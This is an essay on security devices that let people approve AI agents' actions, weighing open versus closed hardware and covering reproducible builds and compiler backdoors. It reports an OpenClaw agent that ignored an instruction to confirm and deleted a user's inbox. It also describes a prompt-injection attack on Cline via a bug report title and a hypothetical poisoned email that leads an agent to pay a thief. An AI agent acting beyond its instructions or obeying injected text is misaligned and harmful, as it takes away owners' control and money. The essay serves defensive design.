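# Open hardware and software as grounds for trusting security devices that approve AI actions

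## Why a separate device approves what an AI agent does

A security device is a small dedicated computer that holds secret keys and uses them only under set conditions, such as a button press. Familiar examples are USB keys that log employees in to work accounts and hardware wallets that guard the keys to cryptocurrency. In 2026, several makers began to offer approval devices, which are security devices that let a person approve an AI agent's actions. When the agent prepares an action, such as a payment or a code release, the device shows it on its own screen and waits for the person to accept or refuse it.

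Someone who relies on an approval device has to trust that device instead of their laptop. Makers give different reasons to trust their devices. Foundation (2026), an American company, promises "a display you can trust and an operating system you can inspect". Ledger, a French company whose hardware wallets are widely used, keeps part of its firmware closed and gives other reasons. Whether the ability to inspect a device is a good reason to trust it depends on what the device has to do and who might attack it.

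### Agents and the text they read

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. It reads files, opens web pages, runs commands and uses online accounts, often with nobody watching each step. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer. It is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, as the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) pointed out.

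A language model receives its owner's instructions, the emails it reads and the web pages it visits as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. Anyone who can get text to the agent can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In January 2026 an attacker used it against Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an AI model to sort bug reports. The attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a certain package. After the attacker exploited several more flaws, the package went out in an official update, and thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not requested.

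Krebs on Security also relayed the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, read content from strangers and send messages out. An agent that does a firm's bookkeeping has to do all three.

Suppose a small firm owes a supplier $4,800 and has its AI agent make the payment. Someone sends the firm an email that appears to come from the supplier and gives a new account number. The email may contain a hidden command to the agent, or it may be an ordinary lie that could also fool a human clerk. Either way, the agent prepares a payment with the correct amount and the supplier's name but the wrong account number.

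The obvious safeguard is a box on the laptop that asks the bookkeeper to confirm. It is easy to add and may well be enough when the stakes are low, but it is a weak last check on money, partly because the agent may not stop to ask. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. An instruction to ask first is only text in the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it.

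A separate program that intercepts every payment is safer, but it still runs on a machine where the agent, or malware, may have the same rights as the owner. Software with those rights can click "yes" in the approval box or display a fake one. Waqas (2026), in *New TWINLOOT Malware Steals Windows Passwords Via Fake Lock Screen*, described malware that collects passwords through a convincing copy of the Windows lock screen, and a payment box is no harder to copy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that an attacker who takes over a badly configured OpenClaw can filter and rewrite messages before the owner sees them. The bookkeeper's laptop could show the supplier's old account number while the money goes to the new one.

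Fixed limits are another option. According to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026), some wallets already let bots act alone within rules the user sets. Such rules spare people many interruptions and may be the better choice for small, repeated payments. But a rule that allows payments under $5,000 to known suppliers would let this payment through, unless it also fixed the account number. More sophisticated automatic screening can also miss things. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had an AI system checking withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft that Communications of the ACM examined.

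In Foundation's *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026), the company argues that approval has to happen on a surface the agent cannot control, and it rules out the phone along with the laptop. The second step is too quick. A phone that the agent cannot reach is already a separate computer with a separate screen, and malware on the laptop does not automatically control it. What counts against the phone is a matter of degree. It runs a lot of software from a lot of sources, its owner may well give the agent access to it, and, as Foundation fairly observes, people tap notifications by reflex. (They may come to press buttons on dedicated devices by reflex too.)

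### From request to button press

Pressing the button on the device authorizes an action by producing a digital signature. During setup, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside it and a public key that goes to whoever will check approvals, in this case the service that makes the firm's payments. To sign a message, the device typically reduces it to a digest, a short number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The payment service uses the message, the signature and the public key in a calculation that succeeds only if the private key signed exactly that message. If the signature scheme is sound, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature for one account number is not valid for another.

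Three parts of the device help protect the key from misuse. The firmware, the program stored on the device that runs when it is switched on, controls when the key can be used to sign. Many devices also have a secure element, a chip built to protect secrets from physical attack. An approval device also needs a trusted screen, whose contents the connected computer cannot draw or change. Ledger says the secure element in its devices drives the screen directly. It explains that keeping a key offline does not protect an owner who approves the wrong transaction because an insecure screen showed the wrong details.

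To pay the $4,800, the agent writes a request containing the payee's name, the amount and the account number, and software on the laptop sends it to the device over a cable or Bluetooth. The device's firmware shows those fields on its screen. The bookkeeper takes the supplier's contract from a drawer, sees that the account numbers differ and presses "reject". The device signs nothing, so the payment service doesn't pay. If the numbers had matched, she would have pressed "confirm", the device would have signed the fields, and the laptop would have sent the signature to the payment service. Malware on the laptop could still alter the account number, but this wouldn't help an attacker. If the number changed before the request reached the device, the altered number would appear on the device's screen, and if it changed afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

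This works only if the payment service refuses every payment that lacks a signature, because otherwise the agent can bypass the device. The bookkeeper also needs a source for the correct account number other than the planted email. The device displays the thief's account number without marking it as wrong, so a bookkeeper who checks the screen against the email will approve the theft.

Ledger's *Stay in control of your keys*, a sales page, quotes a tester who built a nearly identical case. A poisoned invoice swapped the payout address, and the agent accepted it. The Ledger device displayed where the money would actually go, and the tester rejected the payment. This is a fair demonstration of the screen, but weaker evidence that a bookkeeper would catch the swap, since the tester presumably knew that something was wrong with the invoice.

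### What a touch proves

Login keys look similar to these devices, but they confirm a login rather than the actions that follow it. Under the FIDO standards, which most login keys follow, a website sends the key a fresh random challenge, the owner touches the key, and the key signs the challenge. The signature shows that the registered key is present and that somebody touched it. This protects very well against stolen passwords, but if the bookkeeper logs in to the payment service at nine, an agent on her laptop can still use the open session at eleven. Ledger's devices can also serve as login keys, and the company's documentation, *Security Key*, states that agents can use a session that a person has already opened but cannot open one themselves.

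Yubico, the Swedish maker of the YubiKey, has tried to close this gap. Its new firmware, released on 21 July (Yubico, 2026), includes a preview of a feature that lets applications have the YubiKey sign individual actions. According to Biometric Update, the feature uses a different signing key so that the login credential does not become a general-purpose one. Yubico's *Code and connections* describes a hackathon where developers used the feature to require a touch before an agent could transfer money or modify a database.

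A bookkeeper's touch on a YubiKey proves that she was there, but not that she agreed to pay a particular account. The signature ties her touch to one exact message, so an agent cannot use it for another payment, and an auditor can later establish which message the key signed. But a YubiKey has no screen, and the developers had it sign digests, which look equally meaningless whether the payment goes to the supplier or to a thief. The bookkeeper has to learn what she is approving from the laptop, which may be compromised. Tech Times therefore went too far in concluding that such a touch proves that a human "consciously authorized that specific action".

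The cheaper device is still useful when the computer is not compromised and the agent merely goes further than the owner wanted, as Yue's seems to have done. Requiring a touch for each risky action gives the owner a chance to stop it, and many firms already own the keys. A trusted screen is worth its higher price when the computer may be showing the owner false information.

### The products of 2026

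Foundation's Passport Prime went on general sale on 21 May 2026. Foundation says it combines a Bitcoin wallet, login keys, storage for two-factor codes, a vault for secrets and 50 gigabytes of encrypted storage, all running on KeyOS, the company's own open-source operating system. In its announcement, Foundation presents the device as hardware for authorising AI agents, but lists agent approval as something outside developers can build with its tools rather than as a built-in feature.

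Ledger Agent Stack is a software toolkit for use with devices that Ledger already sells. Ledger released a preview on 10 June, after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents, and launched the toolkit on 16 July (Ledger, 2026). One of its four parts is written instructions that teach a coding agent to connect an application to a Ledger device. The other three are command-line programs that let agents use a personal wallet, a company's Ledger account, or a shared account that needs several people's signatures. An agent can check a balance or read the payment history freely, but sending or swapping funds requires confirmation on the device, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026). Ledger calls the toolkit open source, but not all the firmware in the device is.

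Ledger has since added Agent Intent, a queue where a remote agent leaves proposals for the owner to review when they have time. In an example from the company's documentation, an agent finds a flight to Lisbon for under $300 and drafts a card payment, which the owner confirms on the device. On the same page Ledger warns that these tools are in early development and come "as is".

More approval devices are coming. Torpey (2026), in *Ledger Announces New Phone-Like Crypto Wallet at the Worst Possible Time*, reported on the Ledger Atom, an Android device due in the summer of 2027, on which the secure element takes over the entire screen for approvals. On 20 November, AlphaPoint (2026), which supplies digital-asset systems to institutions, introduced a dedicated device for businesses called Approval Device. The claims in Ledger's June post and Foundation's launch announcement are the makers'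 own, and neither document cites an independent test of the approval step.

### Four adversaries

The planted email is an attack on the agent and the bookkeeper. An approval device must also withstand four other adversaries, who attack the device or the computer attached to it. Inspection helps to a different degree against each of them.

The device is meant to protect against malware on the connected computer. That malware can send the device any message, including malformed ones meant to confuse the firmware, and can display false messages to the owner. A list of attacks from the CHAINS project at KTH, a Swedish technical university, includes a 2020 weakness in Ledger's Nano X. Malicious code on the device's less protected processor could switch off the display while malware on the computer displayed a message saying that the device had frozen and that pressing its buttons would restart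 it. Pressing them would instead approve a payment. Outsiders who can read the firmware and circuit plans can look for faults like this one, but owners may still believe false messages on their computers.

A thief who holds the device can open it and probe the chip for as long as necessary. Protection then depends mostly on the strength of the hardware, which published code does not increase. In 2023 a team from the security firm Unciphered showed on video how it broke into a wallet from OneKey, which, as Fortune (2023) noted, described its product as open source. Inspection can help indirectly if friendly researchers find the weakness before thieves do. Published code does not protect against thieves who attack the owner instead. imToken, a wallet maker, cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of at least 46 violent attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2026 by mid-August.

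An attacker can also tamper with the device before it reaches its owner. Rashid (2018), writing about an attack on an earlier Ledger wallet, distinguished this from an "evil maid" attack, in which someone gets a few minutes alone with a device already in use, though the same methods can work for both. A large case came to light in October 2026, when thieves began draining Ledger owners' wallets; how long the tampering had been going on was still unclear. Torpey reported that some Ledger devices contained a hidden implant that read the 24-word recovery phrase off the screen during setup and sent it out over the mobile network. Anyone who has that phrase can recreate the owner's keys and use them without anyone's approval. The analytics firm Bitquery linked the implants to $102 million taken from 324 wallets, a figure that Ledger has not confirmed. Ledger traced all the confirmed cases to one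 reseller in Southeast Asia; a report of a bugged device from a German shop was still unresolved in mid-October.

An implant of this kind need not change the chip or the firmware, so reading the source code would not reveal it, and somebody has to examine the individual unit. crypto.news reported that a researcher examined a counterfeit Ledger bought from a Chinese marketplace after it failed the maker's authenticity check, and found Wi-Fi and Bluetooth antennas that the real model lacks. Published circuit plans would help owners who are willing to open the case know what belongs inside.

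The last of the four adversaries is the device's maker, against whom inspection helps most. A dishonest maker, or an honest one acting under threat or a secret government order, could write firmware that displays the supplier's account number but signs the thief's. The screen, the button and the secure element would not protect the user, because they all do what the maker designed them to do. The buyer of a closed device has only the maker's word, and perhaps that of a laboratory the maker picked. If people whom the maker neither chose nor bound to secrecy can read the code and confirm that the device runs it, the maker would have to cheat in code that they can see.

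The same reading could also turn up honest mistakes, which can be just as harmful. In the summer of 2026, Coldcard, another hardware wallet, turned out to have a critical flaw in how it generated random numbers. According to imToken, the recovery phrases looked normal and the devices signed transactions as usual, but an owner who had never shown anyone the phrase could still be at risk.

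## What makes a device inspectable, and why that might justify trust

Coldcard's maker had published the device's source code, but the flaw in its random numbers still reached customers. In *Open Source Is Not A Security Property*, Charles Guillemet (2026) drew the lesson for the whole industry that publishing code lets people inspect a device but does not make it secure. Guillemet is Ledger's chief technology officer and has a product to defend, but the distinction is sound. Anyone who argues that people can trust a device because they can inspect it has to explain how inspection justifies that trust.

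### What counts as inspectable

A device is inspectable if people the maker neither chose nor bound to secrecy can examine it. Anyone must be able to get the design or code without the maker's permission and be free to publish what they find. The material must also be detailed enough to show how each part behaves, which means source code for a program and RTL (register-transfer level) code for a digital chip. Engineers generate the chip's physical layout from the RTL.

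The definition applies to one part and one version of a device at a time. If a device has public applications and a secret operating system, only the applications are inspectable. WalletScrutiny, a site that checks wallets against their published code, explains in its review *Foundation Passport Prime* that it treats a product as closed if the maker ships even one update without its source. This seems right, since a single update can change what a device signs.

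In a loose sense, anybody can examine a closed device too. Researchers can buy one, open it and attack it, and they often find flaws this way. The difference is mostly that examining a closed device takes more money and effort. WalletScrutiny says that hiding the code makes an audit "orders of magnitude harder", and Guillemet agrees that it makes breaking a system much more expensive. He counts this as an advantage, because attackers face the extra expense too.

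A device can be inspectable without a free license, which gives people the right to change code and pass it on. A reviewer only needs to read the code, build it and report on it, so WalletScrutiny accepts any license that allows its analysis. Guillemet remarks that Coldcard's code was "not really open source", but he presumably means its license, which didn't affect whether people could find the flaw. A free license may still help indirectly, because it lets competitors build products on the code, and WalletScrutiny expects them to study it carefully first.

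Some makers publish code that people can read but cannot build into a working program. Readers can look for mistakes in it, but they cannot run it or compare it with the program on the device. Published circuit board designs can be similarly incomplete. In *Leading an Open Hardware Renaissance*, the company Foundation urged the makers of two wallets, Coldcard and the BitBox02, to release their circuit design files as well as their schematics. A schematic shows which component connects to which, but a factory needs the layout to make the same board.

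Review under a secrecy agreement is a more serious alternative to public inspection. Tangem makes hardware wallets in the shape of a bank card and withholds their firmware's source code, a policy it describes in *Firmware & Authenticity* as "security through obscurity". The company relies on two outside audits, by Kudelski Security in 2018 and by Riscure in 2023. Kudelski Security's *Audit of Tangem's smartcard wallet code* (2018) reported no backdoor and several security risks, which Tangem's engineers then addressed. The audit did not test the card against physical attacks. This is good evidence from people who read the source, but Tangem chose the auditors, and a skeptic cannot ask someone else to repeat their work.

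An open device can also have commissioned reviews. Before Passport Prime went on sale, the security firm Keylabs audited it and reported five minor problems. One was that the device kept its key material after the last permitted PIN attempt failed. Foundation explained in its *Passport Prime Security Audit Response* (2025) that its developers had removed the erasing step for convenience and had since restored it. The oldest public code for the operating system dates from March 2026, so Keylabs found this mistake before the public could inspect the code.

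To certify a product under Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, a licensed laboratory examines it, and the public learns the result without seeing the full design. The phrase "NDA-free" can mislead. Trezor, a Czech maker of hardware wallets, applies it to a certified Infineon chip in its Safe 7. It means only that Trezor did not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to use the chip, and Infineon may still keep the design secret.

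Attestation lets an owner check which program a device is running, but not whether that program is trustworthy. The device signs a statement identifying the program, and the owner's phone or computer checks the signature. Ledger's version, which it calls a "genuine check", can expose a counterfeit.

Finally, a device can be inspectable even if its owner has no right to replace the software. Passport Prime will only start an operating system signed with two of Foundation's four signing keys. The owner can read the code and change a copy, but cannot run the changed copy on the device. According to Foundation's *Developer pubkey*, owners of the older Passport Core can load their own key and install firmware they have built and signed. Trezor describes the Safe 7 as warning the owner before it runs unofficial firmware, which puts it between the two. Passport Prime's stricter rule has a security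 purpose, because it also stops someone who gets a few minutes alone with the device from running altered software on it.

### The argument in six premises

The case for trusting an inspectable approval device goes as follows. Each premise appears with the strongest doubt about it.

1. The device is the last check, so nothing later catches its failure. The payment service pays whenever the signature is valid. A careful firm can add further checks, however, such as requiring signatures from two devices by different makers, so that neither maker could steal the money alone.

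2. Independent examination is better evidence than a maker's word or a certificate. The maker profits from a good result and often pays for the certificate. Yet a paid laboratory with confidential documents, costly equipment and months to spend may learn far more than outsiders who read public code in their spare time.

3. Publication makes that examination possible. It does the same for attackers, and Guillemet argues that AI now lets them search thousands of public codebases for flaws at very low cost.

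4. Competent people do examine published designs, and makers fix the flaws they find. Guillemet replies that professional security researchers do not review code for free. Some flaws also have no complete remedy in devices already sold, as Trezor (2026) acknowledged after a laser attack succeeded against a chip used in the Safe 7.

5. What the examiners examined is what the owner holds. People can compare two programs bit by bit, but Guillemet points out that no such comparison can tie a published chip design to the chip in someone's hand.

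6. What the screen shows is what the device signs. An honest device may be unable to interpret or check what it is signing. In its default setting, according to Foundation's *Security*, Passport Prime does not verify the amounts that determine a Bitcoin fee, and it warns the owner that the fee "May be higher".

The case for openness is that outsiders can examine the device, some of them do, and makers act on what they report. The device's role as the last check shows how much is at stake, but that is equally true of a closed device. The bookkeeper with the $4,800 invoice benefits from the outsiders' work only if her device matches the one they examined and signs what it shows her.

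A weaker version of the argument doesn't require anyone to have read the code yet, as long as the maker fears that somebody will. WalletScrutiny wants code to be public partly because people looking for fame and bug bounties could find a backdoor, so a maker would not dare to add one. That fear could deter a dishonest maker or employee, provided that the published code is the code on the device, but it does not stop programmers from making honest mistakes they don't notice.

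In an early essay on open hardware, Foundation argued against closed devices on the grounds that an employee at Ledger could add a vulnerability to the closed firmware, or a government could get a backdoor into the chip, and owners would never know. To guard against a rogue employee, Ledger has an outside laboratory audit its entire operating system before each release. The audit addresses that risk well, but it is weaker protection against a company acting under government orders, because the company also chooses the laboratory.

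Even if all six premises are true, they support only the claim that an inspectable device deserves more trust than a closed one that is otherwise as good. Ledger disputes that the open alternatives are otherwise as good. It buys its secure element from STMicroelectronics under an agreement that forbids it to publish the code that controls the chip's circuits. Ledger says it had to choose between this chip and a less secure one with a fully open operating system. Guillemet adds that an open secure element of the same quality is mostly wishful thinking, given the decades of experience and billions of dollars behind the closed ones. A buyer who worries more about thieves than about the manufacturer could accept the argument for openness and still reasonably buy a Ledger.

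### Hard cases

Suppose a maker publishes all of its own code, but the program also needs a library that the maker isn't allowed to release. Outsiders can inspect the published code and may find serious mistakes in it, but they can't inspect the device as a whole. The missing library could do anything, and without it nobody can build a program to compare with the one on the device. Passport Prime's bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, has a related problem. Outsiders can build it from public source, but Foundation's recent releases contain it only in encrypted form. WalletScrutiny therefore couldn't compare its own build with the released bootloader, and left the bootloader out of its verdict.

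A closed device with flawless attestation is harder to judge, and Tangem's card is close to being one. Tangem says its phone app verifies both the chip and the firmware, and that nobody can change the firmware once it is on the card. After auditing the code, Kudelski Security also took steps to "freeze" it and rule out later changes. If all of this worked perfectly and the card held the audited version, the owner would know that it ran exactly the program a laboratory had approved. That would be strong protection against counterfeits and malicious updates, and some open devices offer less. But the card would still not be inspectable, because no outsider could read the code to find out whether the laboratory had missed something or Tangem had misled it.

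An open chip design in a sealed package raises the opposite difficulty. Anyone can study the design, but the package could contain a different chip. In *Precursor*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2020) argued that trust in a particular piece of hardware should ideally rest on evidence that its user can collect with fairly inexpensive tools. By that standard, publishing the design of a sealed chip is only a start. It is clearer to call the design inspectable and to ask separately whether the chip matches it, because a buyer could otherwise assume that an open design guarantees a matching chip.

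A fully open device can be inspected, but until someone outside the maker does so, there is no independent evidence that it is free of mistakes. A closed device with a good laboratory report may well be the safer purchase. But anyone can have the open device examined without the maker's consent. A bank that wanted to give it to a thousand employees could hire a laboratory of its choice, decide what to test and publish the results. The small firm with the $4,800 invoice probably cannot afford this and has to hope that somebody else will do it.

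### Six products, layer by layer

No product in the table below is open in every layer, and it matters which layers are closed. The chip runs the boot code, which loads the operating system, which runs the applications. A payment application may send the operating system the account number it is about to sign, but a malicious operating system could display a different one. Open applications therefore give limited assurance when the layers beneath them are closed.

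Two of the products come from Huang's projects. Precursor is a handheld device with a keyboard and screen. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits people can configure after it leaves the factory. The Baochip-1x is a newer chip, sold on a small board for developers rather than as a finished device. The entries are based on the makers' own statements, except for the findings on Passport Prime's builds and bootloader, which come from WalletScrutiny. "Not stated" means that the maker's documentation does not give a clear answer.

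| Product | Chip design | Boot code | Operating system | Applications | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Closed | Closed | Partial: some code public, low-level code closed | Open | Impossible for the whole operating system; not stated for applications |
| Tangem | Closed | Closed | Closed | Partial: phone app public, card firmware closed | Impossible for the card |
| Trezor Safe 7 | Partial: one of three chips has a partly published design | Open | Open | Open, as part of the firmware | Trezor says anyone can build and verify the software |
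| Passport Prime | Closed | Partial: source public, recent releases encrypted | Open, apart from firmware inside some bought-in chips | Partial: built-in apps open, others up to their developers | Partial: outsiders matched three releases, without the bootloader |
| Precursor | Partial: open processor design on a bought-in FPGA | Open | Open | Open | Not stated |
| Baochip-1x | Partial: most of the RTL public | Not stated | Open | Depends on the device built around it | Not stated |

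Ledger's row shows how loosely people use the word "open". The company describes Ledger OS to developers as an "open-source framework", and developers can publish the applications they write for it. But Ledger's *Hardware architecture* states that the firmware in the secure element is closed under a secrecy agreement. The public parts of the operating system include the code that receives commands and passes them on. Someone who reads the code of a Ledger payment application can check what it passes to the system to display and sign, but has to trust Ledger and its laboratory that the system displays and signs exactly that.

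Trezor says all the software in its devices is open source, so its entry is "partial" because of the chips. The Safe 7 has an ordinary processor and two secure elements. One secure element, TROPIC01, comes from Trezor's sister company Tropic Square. According to Trezor's *What is the TROPIC01 chip?*, the public can read the chip's full datasheet and a description of its commands, and use published models to test it. The chip's controller also uses an open processor design. This is much more than secure-element makers usually publish, but some of the chip remains proprietary, and the other two chips have closed designs.

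Passport Prime has the best outside evidence on whether its released code matches its published code. WalletScrutiny rebuilt versions 1.2.1, 1.3.0 and 1.3.1 of its operating system, and in each case all 119 components it checked matched Foundation's published files. Foundation has since moved to the 1.4 series. Foundation's *Building KeyOS!* (2024) promised a catalog of other developers' applications, all of them open source and reproducible, but the company now says that there is no catalog and that it does not review such applications. Owners decide which publishers to trust, and the operating system keeps each application from reading the others' data unless the owner permits it. An outside developer's application for approving AI agents' actions could therefore be closed source, even on this device.

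Foundation also calls the device's hardware open source, although its main processor and secure element are closed products from Microchip. The early essay was more careful, promising to identify the components that still require trust and naming the processor and secure element as examples.

Precursor is open at a lower level. Betrusted, the project behind it, publishes open-source work ranging from the processor design to the user's software. It also deliberately keeps the system simple, arguing that nobody has time to review every release of something as large as Linux or Firefox.

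The Baochip-1x shows that Ledger's claim that every wallet depends on closed low-level code and a closed circuit design is now too strong. Ledger used that claim to argue that an open operating system on a weaker chip gains its owner little. *What It Is, Why I'm Doing It Now* (Huang, 2026) explains that anyone can inspect and simulate every part of the Baochip-1x that computes on data. The closed parts include the framework that carries data between the chip's components, the USB circuitry and the analog components. Huang compares them to wires, because what goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other, and outsiders can test whether it does. He concedes that such tests cannot definitively rule out a backdoor.

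A closed part weakens the case for trust less if the rest of the device limits what it can do. Slides on Passport Prime's wireless link, published by Blockchain Commons (2025), describe the device's Bluetooth chip as "a black box". The main processor encrypts and signs every message before passing it to that chip, so a malicious Bluetooth chip could block a payment request but could not read it or change the account number. No such safeguard limits the main processor, which handles the account number unencrypted and controls what the bookkeeper sees.

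## Checking that the published code is the code on the device

An expert who reviews an approval device's source code reads text on a website, but the device used by the bookkeeper with the $4,800 invoice runs machine code, the numbers a processor executes. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine code, usually on the maker's computers. The expert's review helps the bookkeeper only if somebody can show that the machine code in her device came from the source code the expert read. For software, most of this can be done with fairly little effort. It is harder to check the program once it is inside the device.

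### How an expert's reading reaches an owner's copy

Programmers can compute a hash, the same kind of short digest that a security device signs, for a file of any size. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash, so two strangers who get the same hash can conclude that they have the same file.

In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, on his blog bunniestudios, Huang argues that people can reasonably trust open-source software they have never read because of hashes. Hashes give software "a mechanism for the near-perfect transfer of trust" from the experts who audit a program to everyone with an identical copy, but hardware has no equivalent.

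Programmers also use hashes to protect a program's history. Git, the most common tool for tracking changes to source code, computes a hash for each new version from the files, a note about the change and the previous version's hash. If someone alters an earlier version, the hash of every later version changes too, and anyone who recorded a later hash can notice. A reviewer who read last year's version can therefore read only what has changed since. Somebody still has to read those changes, because a maintainer can openly add malicious code.

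When a version is ready, the maker typically labels it with a tag, such as "1.3.1", and signs the compiled program. The signature protects against tampering on the way to the device, but not against a dishonest maker, who can also sign a malicious program.

### Rebuilding a release

The source code and the compiled program are different files, so comparing their hashes can't show whether one was built from the other. A reproducible build lets outsiders compile the source themselves and get exactly the maker's program, bit for bit. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm asks a programmer to check a new release of her device's firmware.

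1. She fetches the source code at the release's tag and notes its hash. She takes it from the version history instead of a separately packaged archive, since an archive can contain extra files, as in the xz backdoor of 2024.

2. She compiles it with exactly the tools the maker used. Makers often supply a recipe for a container, an isolated software environment with a fixed version of the compiler and every library.

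3. She sets aside the maker's signature. The released file contains one, and she can't recreate it without the maker's private key, so she removes it or overwrites it with zeros.

4. She hashes what remains of the released file and her own build, and compares the results.

Her comparison ignores the part of the file that holds the signature, so she should check that the device treats those bytes only as a signature and never runs them as code.

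If the hashes match, the maker's program came from the published source. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because harmless causes are common. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a longtime contributor to the Reproducible Builds project, lists timestamps first, then build paths, the names of the folders where the program was compiled. Timestamps differ because many tools write the current time into the files they produce. Computers may also list the same files in a different order, which can change the order of the compiled pieces, and another version of the compiler may choose different instructions. Developers fix these problems by setting a standard date, sorting the files and using the same tool versions. Until they do, a backdoor could go unnoticed among the harmless differences.

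A match also doesn't show that the program works correctly. Coldcard's flawed random numbers came from an error in how the build combined its parts. According to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), the maker's own account, the developers had set an option to zero, believing that this would exclude a simple software random number generator. It didn't, and the code that created recovery phrases called that generator instead of the hardware one. Earlier reviews had confirmed that the hardware generator's code was in the firmware, but not that the recovery phrases used it. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, put the randomness on the worst-affected models at roughly 40 bits instead of 128, which leaves an attacker about a trillion possibilities to try. Anyone who rebuilt that firmware faithfully would have reproduced the flaw.

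### How often rebuilds match

WalletScrutiny's page *Know your wallet like you built it* gives running totals for 4,923 wallets. WalletScrutiny sets most aside as irrelevant, for example because they are defunct or don't hold bitcoin. Others fail for reasons such as leaving the keys with the provider. The source code decided the verdict for the remaining 343. Of these, 221 lacked some of the source, three had code that WalletScrutiny could not match to the released program, and 119 passed every test. The totals include phone and desktop apps, so they don't give a rate for hardware wallets, but they suggest that missing source code is the usual obstacle and that builds mostly match once everything is public. Some of the passes may be old, because volunteers do the checking and can't cover every release.

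Debian, a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of packages, has better figures. Levsen reported in May 2026 that for ordinary PC processors, 97.2% of the packages in Debian's next version, forky, could be rebuilt to match what Debian distributes. The figure was 95.6% for trixie, the current stable version, and only 82.7% for trixie's security updates, though just 15 source packages accounted for that last shortfall.

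A separate stress test by Reproducible Builds, which looks for anything that might make a build vary, gives 95.4% for forky. Levsen's figures instead come from repeating Debian's original build as closely as possible. In a follow-up message to Debian's developers, Paul Gevers of Debian's release team said that Levsen's kind of test measures what matters to users, whether others can reproduce the programs they actually run, while acknowledging that some people call it the easy test. Gevers's view seems right for security devices too.

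Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now blocks new packages that others can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though developers can ask for exceptions. If volunteers can do this for a whole operating system, a company that controls all the source code of one small device has little technical excuse not to.

Someone independent still has to rebuild the software. Levsen asked the audience to set up more rebuilding servers, because otherwise everyone would have to trust the existing ones. WalletScrutiny's *Methodology* suggests that people who chose a wallet because it is reproducible should wait for someone to verify each new release before they install it. Waiting is sensible for routine updates but can be dangerous when an update fixes a serious flaw. Coldcard owners, for example, could not safely create new keys until they had the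 corrected firmware, and thieves were already emptying wallets.

### A backdoor that leaves the source clean

Everyone who rebuilds a release uses the same compiler, because the build instructions require it. If that compiler secretly adds malicious code to the firmware, every rebuild will contain it and the hashes will still match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how an attacker could do this without leaving a trace in any source code. The attack works because the Unix C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to produce the next one.

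Thompson first changed the compiler's source so that when the compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added instructions to accept a secret password as well as the real one. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change.

Thompson therefore added code that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler. The inserted code had to reproduce itself, which is possible because a program can be written to print its own text.

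Next, Thompson compiled the altered source once with a normal compiler, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the additions from the source. The source was clean, but whenever somebody compiled it, the installed compiler put the additions back into the compiled program. Recompiling everything from clean source would not help, because the only compiler available was the corrupted one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

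Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the language Go, later asked Thompson for the original code and ran it in an emulator of 1970s Unix. The attack took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, as Cox reported in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), on the blog research!rsc. Thompson had once let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the corrupted compiler. The group noticed a problem because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and ended up with a clean one.

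A corrupted compiler could attack an approval device by finding the firmware code that displays the account number and changing what it displays. It would have to keep finding that code as the firmware changed. Cox observes that attackers have far easier ways to tamper with software, and those are surely the bigger worry for a firm paying a $4,800 invoice. But Thompson's attack matters to the argument for inspection because it makes the program differ from its source even when everybody has read the source carefully.

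### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*, and write *c*(*s*, *T*) for the program that results from compiling *s* with *T*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source with itself, the test has two steps:

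*X* = *c*(*s*, *T*)

*Y* = *c*(*s*, *X*)

The tester then compares *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

*X* and *A* will usually look very different, because different compilers produced their machine code. But if *A* is a faithful compilation of *s*, both do what *s* specifies, so they should produce identical output from the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* gives *A* again, so *Y*, the result of compiling *s* with *X*, should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains a hidden addition that isn't in *s*, nothing in *s* would cause *T* to put the same addition into *X*, and *Y* will differ from *A*.

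*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists the test's requirements. *T* must be able to compile the source, and the compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and settings. *T* can be slow or even malicious, as long as it contains nothing that affects this test. To escape detection, an attacker must corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, without knowing which second compiler a tester will choose, possibly years later. Corrupted hardware on the computers that run the test could also falsify the result.

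Wheeler proved formally that the test works if its assumptions hold. He demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A pass shows that the compiler matches its source, but somebody still has to read that source because it can contain unwelcome behavior. Wheeler cites a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting calls into the programs it compiled to report usage data.

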